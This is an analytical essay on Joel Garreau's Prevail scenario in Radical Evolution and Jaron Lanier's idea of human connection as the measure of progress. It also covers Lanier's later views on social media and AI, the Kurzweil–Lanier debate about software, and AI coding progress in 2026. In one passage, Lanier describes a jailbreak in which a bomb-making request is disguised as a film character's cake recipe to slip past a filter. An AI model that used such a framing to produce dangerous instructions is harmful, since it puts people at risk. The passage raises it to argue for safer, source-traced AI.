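# Joel Garreau's Prevail scenario and Jaron Lanier's part in it

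## What the Prevail scenario says and what it leaves open

The Prevail scenario is one of three futures that the American journalist Joel Garreau described in *Radical Evolution* (2005), a book about what may follow once people can re-engineer their own bodies and minds. In his Heaven scenario technology turns humanity into something far better, and in his Hell scenario it brings catastrophe. People have little say in either, but in Prevail they choose how technology changes them, unevenly and with many setbacks, and enough of their choices take effect to matter. Garreau built the chapter on Prevail around Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician known for his early work on virtual reality, and much of it quotes him directly.

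Garreau, a reporter and editor at *The Washington Post*, came to the subject because the late 1990s puzzled him. The internet and the mobile phone were spreading fast, yet the decade seemed to him socially a "snooze", without the upheaval that new technology had brought in the past. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the prologue to the book, he argues that culture and values lag behind technology, so the upheaval arrives late and with great force. He compares the 1990s with the 1950s, a decade of missiles, mainframes and television whose cultural revolution came in the 1960s.

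The technologies he has in mind are genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules), which he shortens to GRIN. Garreau argues that they act on minds, memories, metabolisms and children, whereas fire, farming and antibiotics acted on people's surroundings. He also argues that each speeds up the others, and he calls the resulting exponential change the Curve. He models it on Moore's Law, the rule that computing power doubles about every eighteen months. In *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, a review of the book, the biologist James Bradley (2007) repeats Garreau's count of nearly thirty doublings so far, an increase approaching a billionfold. But Bradley points out that objective data for such a curve exist only for information technology, so Garreau is extrapolating for the other three.

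The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the spokesman for the Heaven scenario, in which something "far more grand" replaces present humanity within two generations. Kurzweil expects microscopic robots to enhance the brain, and minds eventually to outlive their bodies. He also expects the Singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast for anyone to comprehend. In this scenario, disease and poverty disappear, and beauty, wisdom and love increase. *The Future of Humankind*, Scientific American's review of the book, says that all this happens largely without anyone deliberately steering it.

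Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, represents the Hell scenario, in which humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years. In an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would threaten human survival. He worried most about self-replication, whether in engineered pathogens or in tiny machines that could outcompete natural life. He wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether.

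### Scenarios and forecasts

Garreau uses "scenario" in the sense that corporate planners gave it. At the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack told senior executives plausible stories about how the world around the company might develop. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), planning of this kind "has never really been about predicting the future". In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explained the move away from forecasting. Forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and occasionally enormous.

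In the prologue, for example, Garreau asks the reader to picture a daughter, now in second grade, coming home from law school fifteen years later. Some of her classmates have total recall, can go a week without sleep, and can share thoughts without visible equipment. They call themselves "Enhanced" and call her a "Natural". She is writing a paper on whether a Natural can give informed consent to a relationship with an Enhanced. Garreau based the scene on engineering that already had funding, and he says it is not a prediction. He wants readers to notice how much of the law rests on the assumption that everyone shares one human nature.

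In *Prevail*, the sixth chapter of his book, Garreau writes that when someone in a scenario session says "Oh, that can't happen", there is probably an unexamined assumption behind the remark. He sees bringing such assumptions into the open as a main purpose of the exercise. He also thinks it dangerous to attach probabilities to scenarios and then ignore the ones that look unlikely, because improbable events with large effects (his example is Pearl Harbor) are the ones that shock. He therefore gives Prevail no probability. Critics can't fault him for a bad forecast, but they can fairly ask whether the story is plausible and whether anyone could recognise it coming true.

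### The definition

Garreau allows for unlimited versions of Prevail. In the summary that closes the chapter he gives two principles that they all share:

- Humans have a long record of "muddling through", by which he means reaching improbable futures in defiance of historical forces that seemed inevitable.
- This record rests on ordinary people who, when the odds are heavily against them, find it in themselves to do what is right.

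He credits Lanier with two more, though the wording is Garreau's:

- Even if technology advances exponentially, people can still creatively shape its effect on human nature and society, in largely unpredictable ways. Technology need not determine history.
- The key measure of success is the growing intensity of links between humans, not between transistors. Any transcendence of present human nature will be social, with many people changing together, and no lone superman will achieve it.

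"Muddling through" already had an established meaning in political science. Charles Lindblom used it in a 1959 essay to describe how officials make policy. They compare a few options that differ slightly from existing practice, try one, and correct it later. Garreau does not cite Lindblom in the chapter, and his idea is broader. He means whole populations, not just administrators, improvising their way out of extreme danger, and he expects the eventual change to be radical rather than a series of small steps.

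The four principles concern history, character and values, and a reader could accept all of them without knowing what a Prevail world would look like. Garreau gives a more exact condition later in the summary, where he contrasts Prevail with the other two scenarios. In Prevail, he writes, humans are "picking and choosing their futures in an effective manner". They succeed in slowing change they think is bad or speeding up change they think is good.

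He does not count rhetoric with little practical result, protest that changes little, or resistance that only drives the technology abroad, so that the Curve continues in Asia, say, instead of North America. By this severe standard, a country that banned a technology and watched a rival develop it would not have prevailed, however sincere the ban. The writer and futurist Jamais Cascio, whom Garreau consulted early in the writing, thought the book underplayed international competition as a driver of technology (Cascio 2006, *Remaking Ourselves*). His criticism is directly relevant to the last exclusion because competition between countries is the most likely reason for a local victory to achieve nothing.

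Garreau leaves most other things open. Under "predetermined elements", the planners' term for what is already fixed, he writes "Few", and he considers this uncertainty about where human nature is heading a strength of the scenario. He names two critical uncertainties. One is whether the curves of technological change will keep accelerating smoothly or may slow, reverse or stop. The other is whether smooth curves in technology would produce a smooth curve in human culture. Prevail could happen even if the Curve never slowed, since people might still shape the technology's effects.

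### Why Garreau denies that Prevail is a midpoint

Garreau rejects the idea that Prevail is halfway between his other two scenarios, Heaven and Hell. In the chapter, he arranges Kurzweil, Joy and Lanier as the corners of a triangle, and he rejected the idea again ten years later in an essay for the analysis firm Stratfor. The names Heaven and Hell still make it natural to put the third scenario between them. Bradley places it "somewhere between Heaven and Hell", and *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (2007), by the religion scholar Curtis Thompson, calls it "middle-of-the-road".

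His reason is that Heaven and Hell share a premise. In *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, Garreau (2015) calls them mirror images, since both project the smooth curve of Moore's Law onto the fate of the human race, one upward and the other downward. That is technological determinism, the view that technology sets the course of history and human choice matters little. A midpoint between the two would still be deterministic and would only predict a mediocre result. Prevail instead assumes that even a smooth curve in technology is unlikely to describe human fortunes.

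The contrast fits the scenarios better than the people associated with them. Joy called for researchers to abandon dangerous work, which makes little sense unless he thought they could. Cascio accurately reports that Joy regards disaster as unavoidable unless development of these technologies stops. If the world had taken Joy's advice and kept to it, the result would meet Garreau's definition of Prevail. Joy and Lanier differ largely in how much they expect people to accomplish, and in whether they think people should try to give up the technology.

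The attack on determinism was not new either. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, had already answered Joy that technological prophets suffer from tunnel vision, which makes a technology-driven future look unavoidable. The opposing view also has a serious tradition behind it. Neumann (2013), in *Objectifying Humans*, examines Garreau's scenarios through the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who held that technique, the efficient method of doing anything, had become autonomous from individuals. If Ellul was right, people cannot make the effective choices that define Prevail. Garreau doesn't refute this view in the chapter, and he calls Prevail a hunch and a faith in human "cussedness".

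### The nine early warning signs

Garreau ends the summary with nine developments that would suggest Prevail is coming true. Four concern the pace of technology and its social effect:

- Technologies that once seemed inevitable take much longer than expected, and predictions common in the early 21st century come to sound silly.
- Moore's Law runs into physical limits and stops being a reliable guide.
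- People no longer see computing power as growing exponentially, because software cannot keep up.
- Exponential change in technology shows little correlation with the development of society.

The other five concern restraint by researchers and societies:

- Resistance to the Curve has an actual effect worldwide.
- The world comes to regard certain technologies of human enhancement as worth slowing or stopping, in the way that it prevented the use of nuclear weapons in the second half of the 20th century.
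- Researchers voluntarily stop working on topics they consider too dangerous.
- Researchers refuse funding for topics they consider too perilous, at a cost to promotion and tenure.
- Researchers refuse funding from organisations they consider too problematic, such as corporations and the military.

### Is the scenario too vague?

The *Scientific American* reviewer complained that Garreau's scenarios "are not very carefully delineated" and that it was unclear whether they are all separate possibilities. Part of the confusion is over how many there are. The reviewer lists a Curve scenario and a Singularity scenario beside Heaven, Hell and Prevail, while BookBrowse (2005) treats the later chapter "Transcend" as one more. Some of this clears up if the Curve is read as a premise that all three main futures can accommodate, and the Singularity as an event that belongs to Heaven and Hell.

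A harder problem is that Garreau named Heaven and Hell for their outcomes, very good and very bad, but Prevail for who is in control. Suppose people deliberately chose enhancement at every step and ended up long-lived, brilliant and free of disease. That future would fit both Heaven, because of its outcome, and Prevail, because people chose it. Readers did confuse the two. Cascio describes Heaven as a world where "we make the right choices", which is almost the reverse of the *Scientific American* reviewer's reading, in which the benefits arrive without anyone steering. People could also choose effectively but badly and bring about a disaster, which raises the question of whether that would be Prevail or Hell. Garreau's definition of Prevail doesn't require people to choose wisely, although everything in his tone implies a good ending.

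Overlap between the scenarios would probably not trouble Garreau much, since he says in the prologue that the future usually turns out to be a combination of all the stories people construct to anticipate it. Outcomes can mix, but claims about control are harder to combine, because people's choices either changed the course of a given technology or didn't. It may make sense to apply the definition to one technology at a time, since people could prevail over human cloning, for example, and fail with engineered viruses.

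Garreau makes the other charge against himself. He concedes that Prevail does not "assign a path" to its outcome, and adds that the mean-spirited may say it expects "a very large miracle", and the sympathetic many millions of small ones. It seems half right to reply that a scenario is not a plan, and that nobody could write down in advance the route to a future made by countless improvised choices. Scenario planners don't have to give probabilities, but Wack gave Shell's executives stories about how events might develop, and a story needs some sequence. The law student's homecoming has more of a sequence than anything in the general definition of Prevail.

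The definition can also be applied to very different things. Garreau later directed a Prevail Project at Arizona State University, and according to ASU News' *Prevail Project launches global gathering place*, several writers explained for the project's website what prevailing meant to them. The novelist Bruce Sterling called it a "moral act". The environmentalist Bill McKibben described it as non-violent resistance to an oil pipeline, which he admitted was unlikely to succeed. Garreau's own exclusions would rule out a protest that failed to change anything.

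So the nine signs have to supply most of the testable content, and some are weaker evidence than others. Some would be just as likely in a world where nobody had chosen anything. If chips reach a physical limit or software stays too unreliable, the Curve flattens by itself. That would count against Heaven and Hell, at least on Garreau's dates, but it would not be evidence that people were choosing their futures. The lack of correlation between technology and society is an even weaker sign because of the lag Garreau describes in the prologue. On his account, a quiet decade comes before an upheaval, so an observer in 1999 could have seen this sign at the start of any of the three scenarios.

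Refusals by individual researchers are also ambiguous. Frightened scientists might abandon a field in the early years of Hell while less scrupulous colleagues carried on, and a few abstainers would hardly delay Heaven. The signs that do distinguish Prevail from the other scenarios are worldwide resistance with a real effect and global agreement to slow particular technologies, but these nearly restate the definition of Prevail, which makes them less useful as early warnings. The sign of Hell that the *Scientific American* reviewer quotes, that "almost unimaginably bad things are happening", likewise nearly restates the definition of Hell. The sign of Heaven in the same review, that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage, could come early but would fit almost any future.

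None of the nine signs is about speeding up good technologies, although Garreau's definition covers that as well as slowing bad ones. Cascio noticed the same imbalance in the scenario as a whole. The signs also omit connection between people, which Garreau reports as Lanier's key measure of whether Prevail has succeeded.

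## Lanier's measure of progress: connection between people

Lanier founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual-reality equipment, in the 1980s, and he now works for Microsoft. He also owns and plays more than a thousand musical instruments. He has spent much of his career criticising how his own industry thinks about people.

In his conversations with Garreau for the Prevail chapter, Lanier tried to define a measure of progress other than computing power, and he chose connection between people. His mother died in a car accident when he was nine, and he attributes all his later work to the search for "the connection I lost".

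### Why not technology or morality?

According to Garreau, Lanier sees three "ramps" of human progress. He uses the word "ramp" because it doesn't imply exponential growth. The technological and economic ramp runs from fire and the wheel to the computer. The moral ramp starts with the Ten Commandments. The connection ramp is the growth in the number, quality and variety of ways people can reach each other, and Lanier thinks it is the important one.

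Lanier rejects the technological ramp because it reduces people to what can be counted. A microchip has fixed boundaries, so its price and speed are easy to measure. The US Constitution has lasted since the age of the horse, which suggests that it is very sophisticated, but nobody has a unit for measuring that. Lanier asks whether cheaper chips have made anyone smarter, and at the time he thought computers were making people less smart.

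Lanier believes in moral progress. Garreau supports him with the example of Genghis Khan's Mongols, who killed nearly as many people as died in the Second World War, using only fire and swords, when the world's population was far smaller. But Lanier thinks morality is a bad measure of progress, which he explains with the "circle of empathy". Each person draws an imaginary circle around everyone they feel deep compassion for. Young idealists draw a large one. But anyone who refuses to harm insects has to worry about the bugs in the flour, and anyone who extends the same care to bacteria will starve. Universal empathy takes so much energy that little is left for anything else.

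Lanier also objects to ideals that people impose on each other. He thinks someone who builds a utopia on universal goodness is asking everyone else to love the goodness that he loves, and that this is how moral ambition can lead to holy war.

In an interview with The Sun Magazine when he was 44, Lanier said he wanted a "demilitarized zone" at the edge of the circle for cases such as embryos and stem cells, where people with strong and opposed feelings have to live together. He emphatically kept computers outside the circle, which he said put him in an extreme minority among computer scientists, though he would have let them into the zone as a compromise. Garreau reports a stronger version of Lanier's view, in which admitting machines lowers the standing of the humans already inside.

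The argument from exhaustion is the weaker of Lanier's two objections. It shows that the circle must stop somewhere, but a society can make a great deal of moral progress by extending the circle to people it once enslaved, long before it reaches bacteria. The argument about holy wars is better, although people could also fight over the right way to connect. Lanier replies that his ramp assumes people differ and doesn't require anyone to know the right way to live.

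### Martians, children and cuttlefish

Lanier explains the connection ramp to Garreau through three stories. In one, Martians who can enter each other's dreams visit Earth and report home that humans are touching but sad. Humans are conscious and long for one another, yet they live in separate "sacks of skin" with air between them, and they communicate by making odd noises through the hole they eat with. Speech was the earliest way to bridge that gap, followed by writing, drama, printing, the telephone and the internet.

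Writing is important to Lanier's argument because it appeared when people already had modern brains, whereas speech and the brain evolved together. He inferred that writing drew on an ability that nobody had yet used. If that happened once, it could happen again, and he thought he was seeing it in how easily children took to computers.

Lanier tries to explain that ease with a story about childhood. In his account, a very small child can't tell fantasy from reality and so is in effect all-powerful. If the child imagines a 200-foot giraffe made of sapphires, the giraffe is there. The child loses enormous status on entering the real world, where building the giraffe would take a lifetime's work and a permit from the city council. Children accept the loss because the real world is where other people are. Lanier thinks a shared virtual world removes the need to choose, because a child can make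 the giraffe there and other people will see it too. He considered this the first major step up the connection ramp in thousands of years.

This seems overstated. Children who play make-believe together already have imagination and company at once. So do actors and their audiences, and Lanier includes drama on the ramp. A virtual world adds something, since the other children see the giraffe without having to pretend. But it is hard to see why that ranks with the invention of writing.

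Lanier uses the cuttlefish to illustrate where the ramp might lead. A giant cuttlefish has a brain lobe that controls individual pigment cells in its skin through nerve pathways, so it can display moving patterns across its whole body. It uses them to bewilder a crab before pouncing and to signal to other cuttlefish. Lanier told Garreau that researchers at Woods Hole, the marine science centre in Massachusetts, were compiling a dictionary of the patterns, with more than 90 entries so far. He thinks cuttlefish were in many ways better equipped than humans to take over the planet. But they have no childhood with parents to raise them, so whatever one generation learns dies with it, and they never develop a culture.

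In the interview with The Sun Magazine, Lanier connects the cuttlefish to his work on virtual reality. He says people have to use symbols to convey many ideas, but in virtual reality they could change their shape and colour and "just become them". His ideal is a creature with the cuttlefish's skin and a human upbringing. The upbringing is essential because the cuttlefish already has a superb display but has made no progress on the ramp.

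### Infinite games

Lanier's ramp has no top, and here he draws on *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986) by James Carse, a scholar of religion at New York University. People play a finite game to win. It has a beginning, an end and fixed rules, and the players try to control the outcome in advance. People play an infinite game to keep playing, and they enjoy surprises and change the rules as they go. A lawsuit is a finite game, while Lanier counts "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness" as an infinite one.

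Lanier thinks the Heaven and Hell scenarios treat history as a finite game, with the ending settled in advance. This is why he calls the idea of a Singularity "profoundly uncreative". He told Garreau that if Kurzweil or Joy turned out to be right, he would be disappointed mostly because the outcome was so dull.

A future's dullness is no evidence that it won't happen. Kurzweil could also answer that it is odd to accuse a Singularity of lacking surprises when nobody can foresee what lies beyond it. Lanier could make a better objection, that if machines take over the inventing, the game might go on forever with humans only watching.

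### Brain chips and display wings

Lanier judges the future by connection between people, so he worries about different things from someone who wants to protect human biology. He told Garreau that if a memory chip made a person weird, they would probably just be an interesting eccentric, as long as they stayed in contact with others and weren't homicidal. He was more afraid of what he called "nerdification", in which people drain the flavour and meaning from their own lives to suit their machines.

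He thinks this happens because people are more flexible than the computers they use. A caller to an airline's automated line soon learns which words it can handle and uses only those. People arrange their finances to get a good score from a credit-rating program, and Lanier told The Sun Magazine that some even borrow money they don't need. A change in software may therefore change its users more than the software itself. He didn't consider this especially dangerous yet, but thought it could become so.

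The airline example is dated because language models can now handle ordinary speech, so callers have much less need to limit their vocabulary. The credit-rating example holds up better, because a lender's program has power over borrowers no matter how well it understands English, and they still have a reason to adapt to it.

Lanier doesn't want to limit how far people change themselves. He told The Sun that in his optimistic scenario, change would be slow and voluntary, and people would have as much choice as possible over the kind of change. This is close to Garreau's definition of Prevail, though Garreau does not require slow change.

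Garreau asks Lanier whether a Natural, Garreau's term for an unenhanced person, could connect with a woman whose wings can display moving pictures from her mind. Lanier says they could, and that he would like such wings himself. He thinks there might be some horror at first but expects curiosity to win, and he says both people would share the responsibility for making contact. The connection would also depend on what she chose to show. Lanier says he wouldn't want to know her if she had gone to the trouble of growing wings and used them to show reruns of the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*.

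The answer is appealing, but the case is easy. The Natural can see a picture on a wing, so this enhancement gives them more to respond to. The law students in Garreau's prologue are a harder case, because the Enhanced share thoughts and the Natural can't take part. Sharing thoughts would bring the Enhanced closer together while cutting them off from everyone else. To say whether connection had increased or decreased, Lanier would need some way to weigh that closeness against the separation.

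### Can anyone measure connection?

Garreau writes that Lanier believes anything people can measure can't be very complex, and that human nature is the ultimate example of something they can't measure. Yet late in the chapter, Lanier recommends his ramp because it rests on "a real measurable achievement", which is whether people have understood each other.

The two statements are compatible if the achievement is small and local. Two people can often check whether they have understood each other by having one restate the other's view and asking whether it is right. But nobody knows how to add up such checks across a society, let alone compare one century with another. Lanier needs that comparison because he says that connection has been increasing gradually, not exponentially, and that the increase is demonstrable. Counting inventions wouldn't support his claim, because thousands of years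 separate writing from the printing press and only decades separate radio, television and the internet, which looks a lot like acceleration. Lanier tells Garreau that the whole idea is "just my best guess", which seems about the right level of confidence.

Garreau says the test is interesting group behaviour, and inventions don't count by themselves. Lanier finds most online games tedious, even those with millions of players, and looks for the interesting societies that might emerge. Garreau's main evidence is "swarming", using mobile phones to gather quickly without a leader, which was new in the early 2000s. He reports that women at the University of St Andrews passed on sightings of Prince William by text message, and that more than a hundred once mobbed him in a bar. He also interviews young people in Washington who no longer fix a time and place to meet before setting out, and settle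 the details by phone on the way.

His most serious case is Manila, where protesters used phones to assemble against President Joseph Estrada, whom they accused of massive corruption. A political scientist there told him that organisers could get a rally together in 30 minutes. Office workers took the lift down to the street, shouted for a while and went back to their desks. Estrada lost power in January 2001.

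This is good evidence that phones helped people act together, but much weaker evidence that they helped people understand each other, because the office workers mostly had to find others who already agreed with them. About three months later, Estrada's supporters, many of them poor, held huge rallies of their own at the same shrine in Manila, so the two sides were still deeply divided. Howard Rheingold, who wrote a book about such "smart mobs", points out in Garreau's chapter that terrorists use the same tools to coordinate attacks. A well-organised terrorist cell would score highly on a measure that counted only the number and speed of links. To exclude such a cell, Lanier has to bring back some of the moral judgment he rejected as a measure.

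Some of the swarmers also had doubts. Bernardo Issel, a writer, said that always knowing about the next event made people more likely to pursue "superficial engagements", and compared the result to MTV. Anna Boyarsky, a 21-year-old intern, said the phone gave her a connection but wasn't a person, and that someone who turned it off for you was showing true love. Garreau includes these worries but still counts swarming as a rise in the ramp. He hasn't shown that it is a rise by Lanier's stricter standard of mutual understanding.

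The chapter's best example of that standard may be a chilli shop in Hatch, New Mexico, where Garreau and Lanier spent most of an hour discussing chillies with the shopkeeper, Felipe Mendoza. Garreau had no way to measure what made the conversation good. Mendoza's customers stick pins in a map to show where they came from, including places as far away as Russia and Iraq. Garreau takes the shop as a metaphor for Prevail because it is both intensely local and connected to the whole world.

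### What Lanier made of it later

Lanier's next books were much gloomier about the networks that were supposed to bring people together. In *Jaron Lanier*, a Los Angeles Times profile and review of *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he recalls the early web as a place where people built free-form home pages and found others with the same odd interests. He complains that Facebook then confined its users to preset fields and gave them "multiple-choice identities" that the company could sell to marketers. He compares this to MIDI, a scheme for representing musical notes that a colleague designed casually for keyboard synthesizers. MIDI became the standard for music software because it was available and easy to build on, and it restricted what musicians could do. Lanier feared that people were becoming "overly defined", like MIDI notes.

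This is the old fear of nerdification, applied to the technology that was supposed to move people up the connection ramp. Lanier had also attacked the online "hive mind" in 2006. That fits the view Garreau reported a year earlier, that connection should make people closer without making them identical. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer agreed that no technology's design is predestined but thought Lanier exaggerated, since most of the writers he knew used Facebook without reducing themselves to fit it. He also thought Lanier blamed programmers for changes that had more to do with capitalism.

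In *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018), Lanier blames a business model for social media's harms: companies profit by modifying their users' behaviour. One of his ten arguments is that social media destroys the capacity for empathy. He argues that because algorithms choose a different feed for each person, nobody can see what other people are reacting to, and it becomes harder to work out why they think as they do. He is applying almost the same standard he used in 2005, whether people have understood each other, and he concludes that social media fails it.

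He has since said much the same about virtual reality. In an April 2025 interview, The Creative Process' *AI, Virtual Reality & Dawn of the New Everything*, he says the term was always supposed to mean something social, and he is surprised at how poor social virtual reality is. He blames the attention economy, which rewards companies for getting people hooked. He also blames the network effect, which makes a network more valuable to each user as more people join. According to StarTalk's *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier*, he argues that low-friction networks therefore concentrate wealth and power and reward the loudest voices. If he is right, adding links can make connection between people worse, and the number of links should not have been part of the measure.

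Lanier gave Garreau both a standard for judging technology and a claim about history, that connection between people has been rising steadily since they learned to speak. He seems to have kept applying the standard in his later work, with results he hadn't expected. Those results make the historical claim much harder to believe, at least for the years since 2005. Lanier told The Creative Process that his generation rushed into the internet with great self-certainty, and that it will take generations to fix what they created.

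The question comes up again with chatbots, because they offer conversation without another person. In March 2025 Lanier published an essay in *The New Yorker* called "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", a title that again places the change in the human. The writer Sherry Turkle has a similar worry. In *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), she says that people start to judge their human interactions "by what the chatbot can deliver". Lanier's story about childhood suggests why that would matter to him. An obliging artificial companion returns adults to the world that small children have to leave, where they get what they imagine but are alone.

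Yet Lanier likes the technology behind AI, and he reconciles it with his measure by arguing that AI is something people make together. He says that talk of a new kind of being hides the people involved. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) made an early version of this case about translation software, which depends on the work of human translators while the profits go to whoever runs the computers. In a January 2023 essay for *Tablet*, Lanier wrote that "there is no AI" and that the reality behind the name is a new kind of social collaboration. He told an audience in April 2026 that this large-scale cooperation is "even more glorious" than an alien angel would be (Brown University, *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI*, 2026). He also told UnHerd in 2023 that people could use the technology to destroy themselves, and that treating it as an alien intelligence leaves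 them with fewer choices about how to handle it.

Lanier proposes tracing each AI answer back to the people whose work contributed most to it, and crediting and paying them. He told The Creative Process that he thinks this is technically possible, that he is working on it, and that it would also make AI safer. For example, someone might trick a model into giving instructions for a bomb by asking for a cake recipe in the voice of a film character who makes bombs. The request and the answer might both pass a filter, but a list of the answer's sources would still include the bomb manual.

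Tracing sources would make AI a more honest collaboration, but it probably would not connect people in the sense Lanier described to Garreau. A chemist whose paper helped produce an answer might receive credit and a small payment but never learn who asked the question or whether they understood her work.

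## Whether exponential technology means exponential social change

Lanier had two reasons for doubting that the Curve would lead where Kurzweil and Joy said, and Garreau's chapter doesn't distinguish between them. Lanier thought software was so unreliable that it would hold back every technology that depended on it. He also thought that even if technology grows exponentially, its effect on people will not.

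The Prevail scenario depends only on the argument about society, because people could still decide what to do with software even if it became excellent. If software had stayed terrible, bad engineering would have delayed the Heaven and Hell scenarios without anyone making a choice.

### Would bad software hold technology back?

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published five years before Garreau's book, Lanier (2000) attacked "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs he found among his colleagues. These included the beliefs that people are no more than patterns of information and that faster chips would make computers better as well as quicker. He accepted Moore's Law, and expected that a machine a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he saw no sign of software keeping up. Programs seemed to get slower and more bloated until they had used up whatever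 the new hardware provided.

Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 this took an hour. By 2000 the program had to run overnight, even on a far faster laptop. He gives several causes. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work of solving it. The parts of a computer improve at different rates, so one of them becomes a bottleneck. In his case, the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. Large programs are also "brittle" because they fill up with old code written for other purposes, and small incompatibilities between the pieces cause failures. Programmers in a hurry make this worse, because planning for whoever has to change the code later is slow and expensive.

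Lanier concluded that if robots ever set out to destroy humanity, a Windows crash would stop them. He told Garreau he was serious, and that super-smart nanobots would "run for nanoseconds between crashes". He also predicted a "planet of the help desks", on which everyone has a job keeping the computers going. Colonel Tim Gibson, a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expressed a milder version of the same worry when he remarked that people expect a ten-dollar telephone to work but expect a computer to have a problem.

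Lanier called software's failings the best insurance humanity had, but they were never very reassuring. A program can do a lot of damage between crashes, and computer viruses spread because software has flaws. An engineered pathogen, once released, doesn't need a computer. Lanier answered that designing one would take cheap and capable software, so the protection depended on his forecast about software being right.

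Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which means getting so caught up in today's difficulties that one misses where the field is going. He recalled biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish the rest in 15 years. He also said that the software that lands aircraft and monitors hospital patients hardly ever fails, and that programs respond slowly because users keep asking for new functions, which use up the gains in speed.

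Kurzweil also gave figures, which Garreau repeats in the chapter. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By 2001, $50 bought a more accurate one with 100,000 words. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development (Garreau writes "value") doubled about every six years, and that the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

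If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, it would grow 32-fold in thirty years. Over the same period, computing power would grow about a million-fold if it doubled every 18 months, the usual figure for Moore's Law. Both kinds of growth are exponential, so Kurzweil was right that software was improving. But hardware would improve by more than 30,000 times as much as software, which is roughly what Lanier was complaining about.

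The speech example is much steeper. The price per word fell from five dollars to a twentieth of a cent, or 10,000-fold, in about 16 years, halving roughly every 14 months. Six-year doubling would have given only a sixfold improvement in that time. The two figures are compatible because one measures what programmers can produce and the other what customers pay. Prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with better programming. Speech Technology's *Speech's Price War* notes that copying software costs next to nothing, and that speech products had moved from special hardware to software alone. Kurzweil had picked an impressive case from his own line of business, and it is weak evidence about software in general.

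Kurzweil had a better argument that didn't depend on these figures. In his own field, pattern recognition, programmers didn't write out every rule. They set up neural networks and similar systems that organised themselves as they learned, and he thought such systems could become more complex without becoming brittle. Lanier knew about related attempts to evolve programs and enjoyed working on them, but he wrote that "while I love Darwin, I won't count on him to write code". He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could outrun the problems of software without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", though he left open the possibility of such achievements.

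### Vinge's test and the software of 2026

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, gave Garreau a rough test of whether it was coming soon. If people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", he said, that would be a really bad sign. A good sign would be large networks that learned from experience to handle difficult jobs reliably, such as air traffic control.

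In 2015 programmers were still writing nearly all software by hand, which by this test was evidence against an early Singularity. The result was still consistent with Kurzweil's dates, because in 2001 he had expected the software for human-level intelligence around 2030 and the Singularity perhaps in 2040 or 2050. The change Vinge was looking for had also begun by 2015. In 2012 a neural network that had learned from examples won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

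By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in February that recent models seem to speed up software developers, whereas the models of early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. In July METR (2026) cited two self-reported estimates of the productivity gain, one about twofold and one about fourfold, and noted that both came with strong warnings. If even the lower estimate is right, programmers' productivity roughly doubled in under two years, a gain Kurzweil had expected to take six.

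The models have also been improving faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models that OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

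These data come from one company and cover only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and that curve also falls. He points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Measures of what finished models can do also suggest acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four such measures.

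Lanier expected hardware to keep improving while software stayed mediocre, and he was wrong. He did make his remark about the nanobots conditional on code in the coming century being at all similar to the code he knew. A trained neural network isn't very similar, although much of its output is now ordinary code that somebody will have to maintain.

The OpenAI data don't fit Kurzweil's smooth curve perfectly either, because they bend sharply in February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then saw the results of two years of ordinary research all at once. gw doesn't claim to be sure of this, but it would fit Lanier's view of scientific history in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), in which explosions of discovery alternate with quieter periods. Kurzweil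 allows for some unevenness, since he builds his long curve out of S-shaped ones, each levelling off as a new technology takes over.

### A lag and a lasting gap

The argument about society begins with Lanier's ramp of increasing human connection. "I am not saying it's accelerating," he told Garreau. Garreau takes him to be arguing that even if technology is on an exponential curve, its impact is not. That goes further than Lanier's words, because connection could rise slowly while work, wealth or war changed much faster.

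In the manifesto, Lanier expected "huge and sudden changes" from technology. His nightmare was that something like Moore's Law would drive the ultra-rich and everyone else so far apart that, by the middle of the century, they would hardly be recognisable as one species. That would be a social effect on an exponential scale, but he denied that technology would be responsible for it. He insisted that whatever happened would be the doing of "individual people who do specific things".

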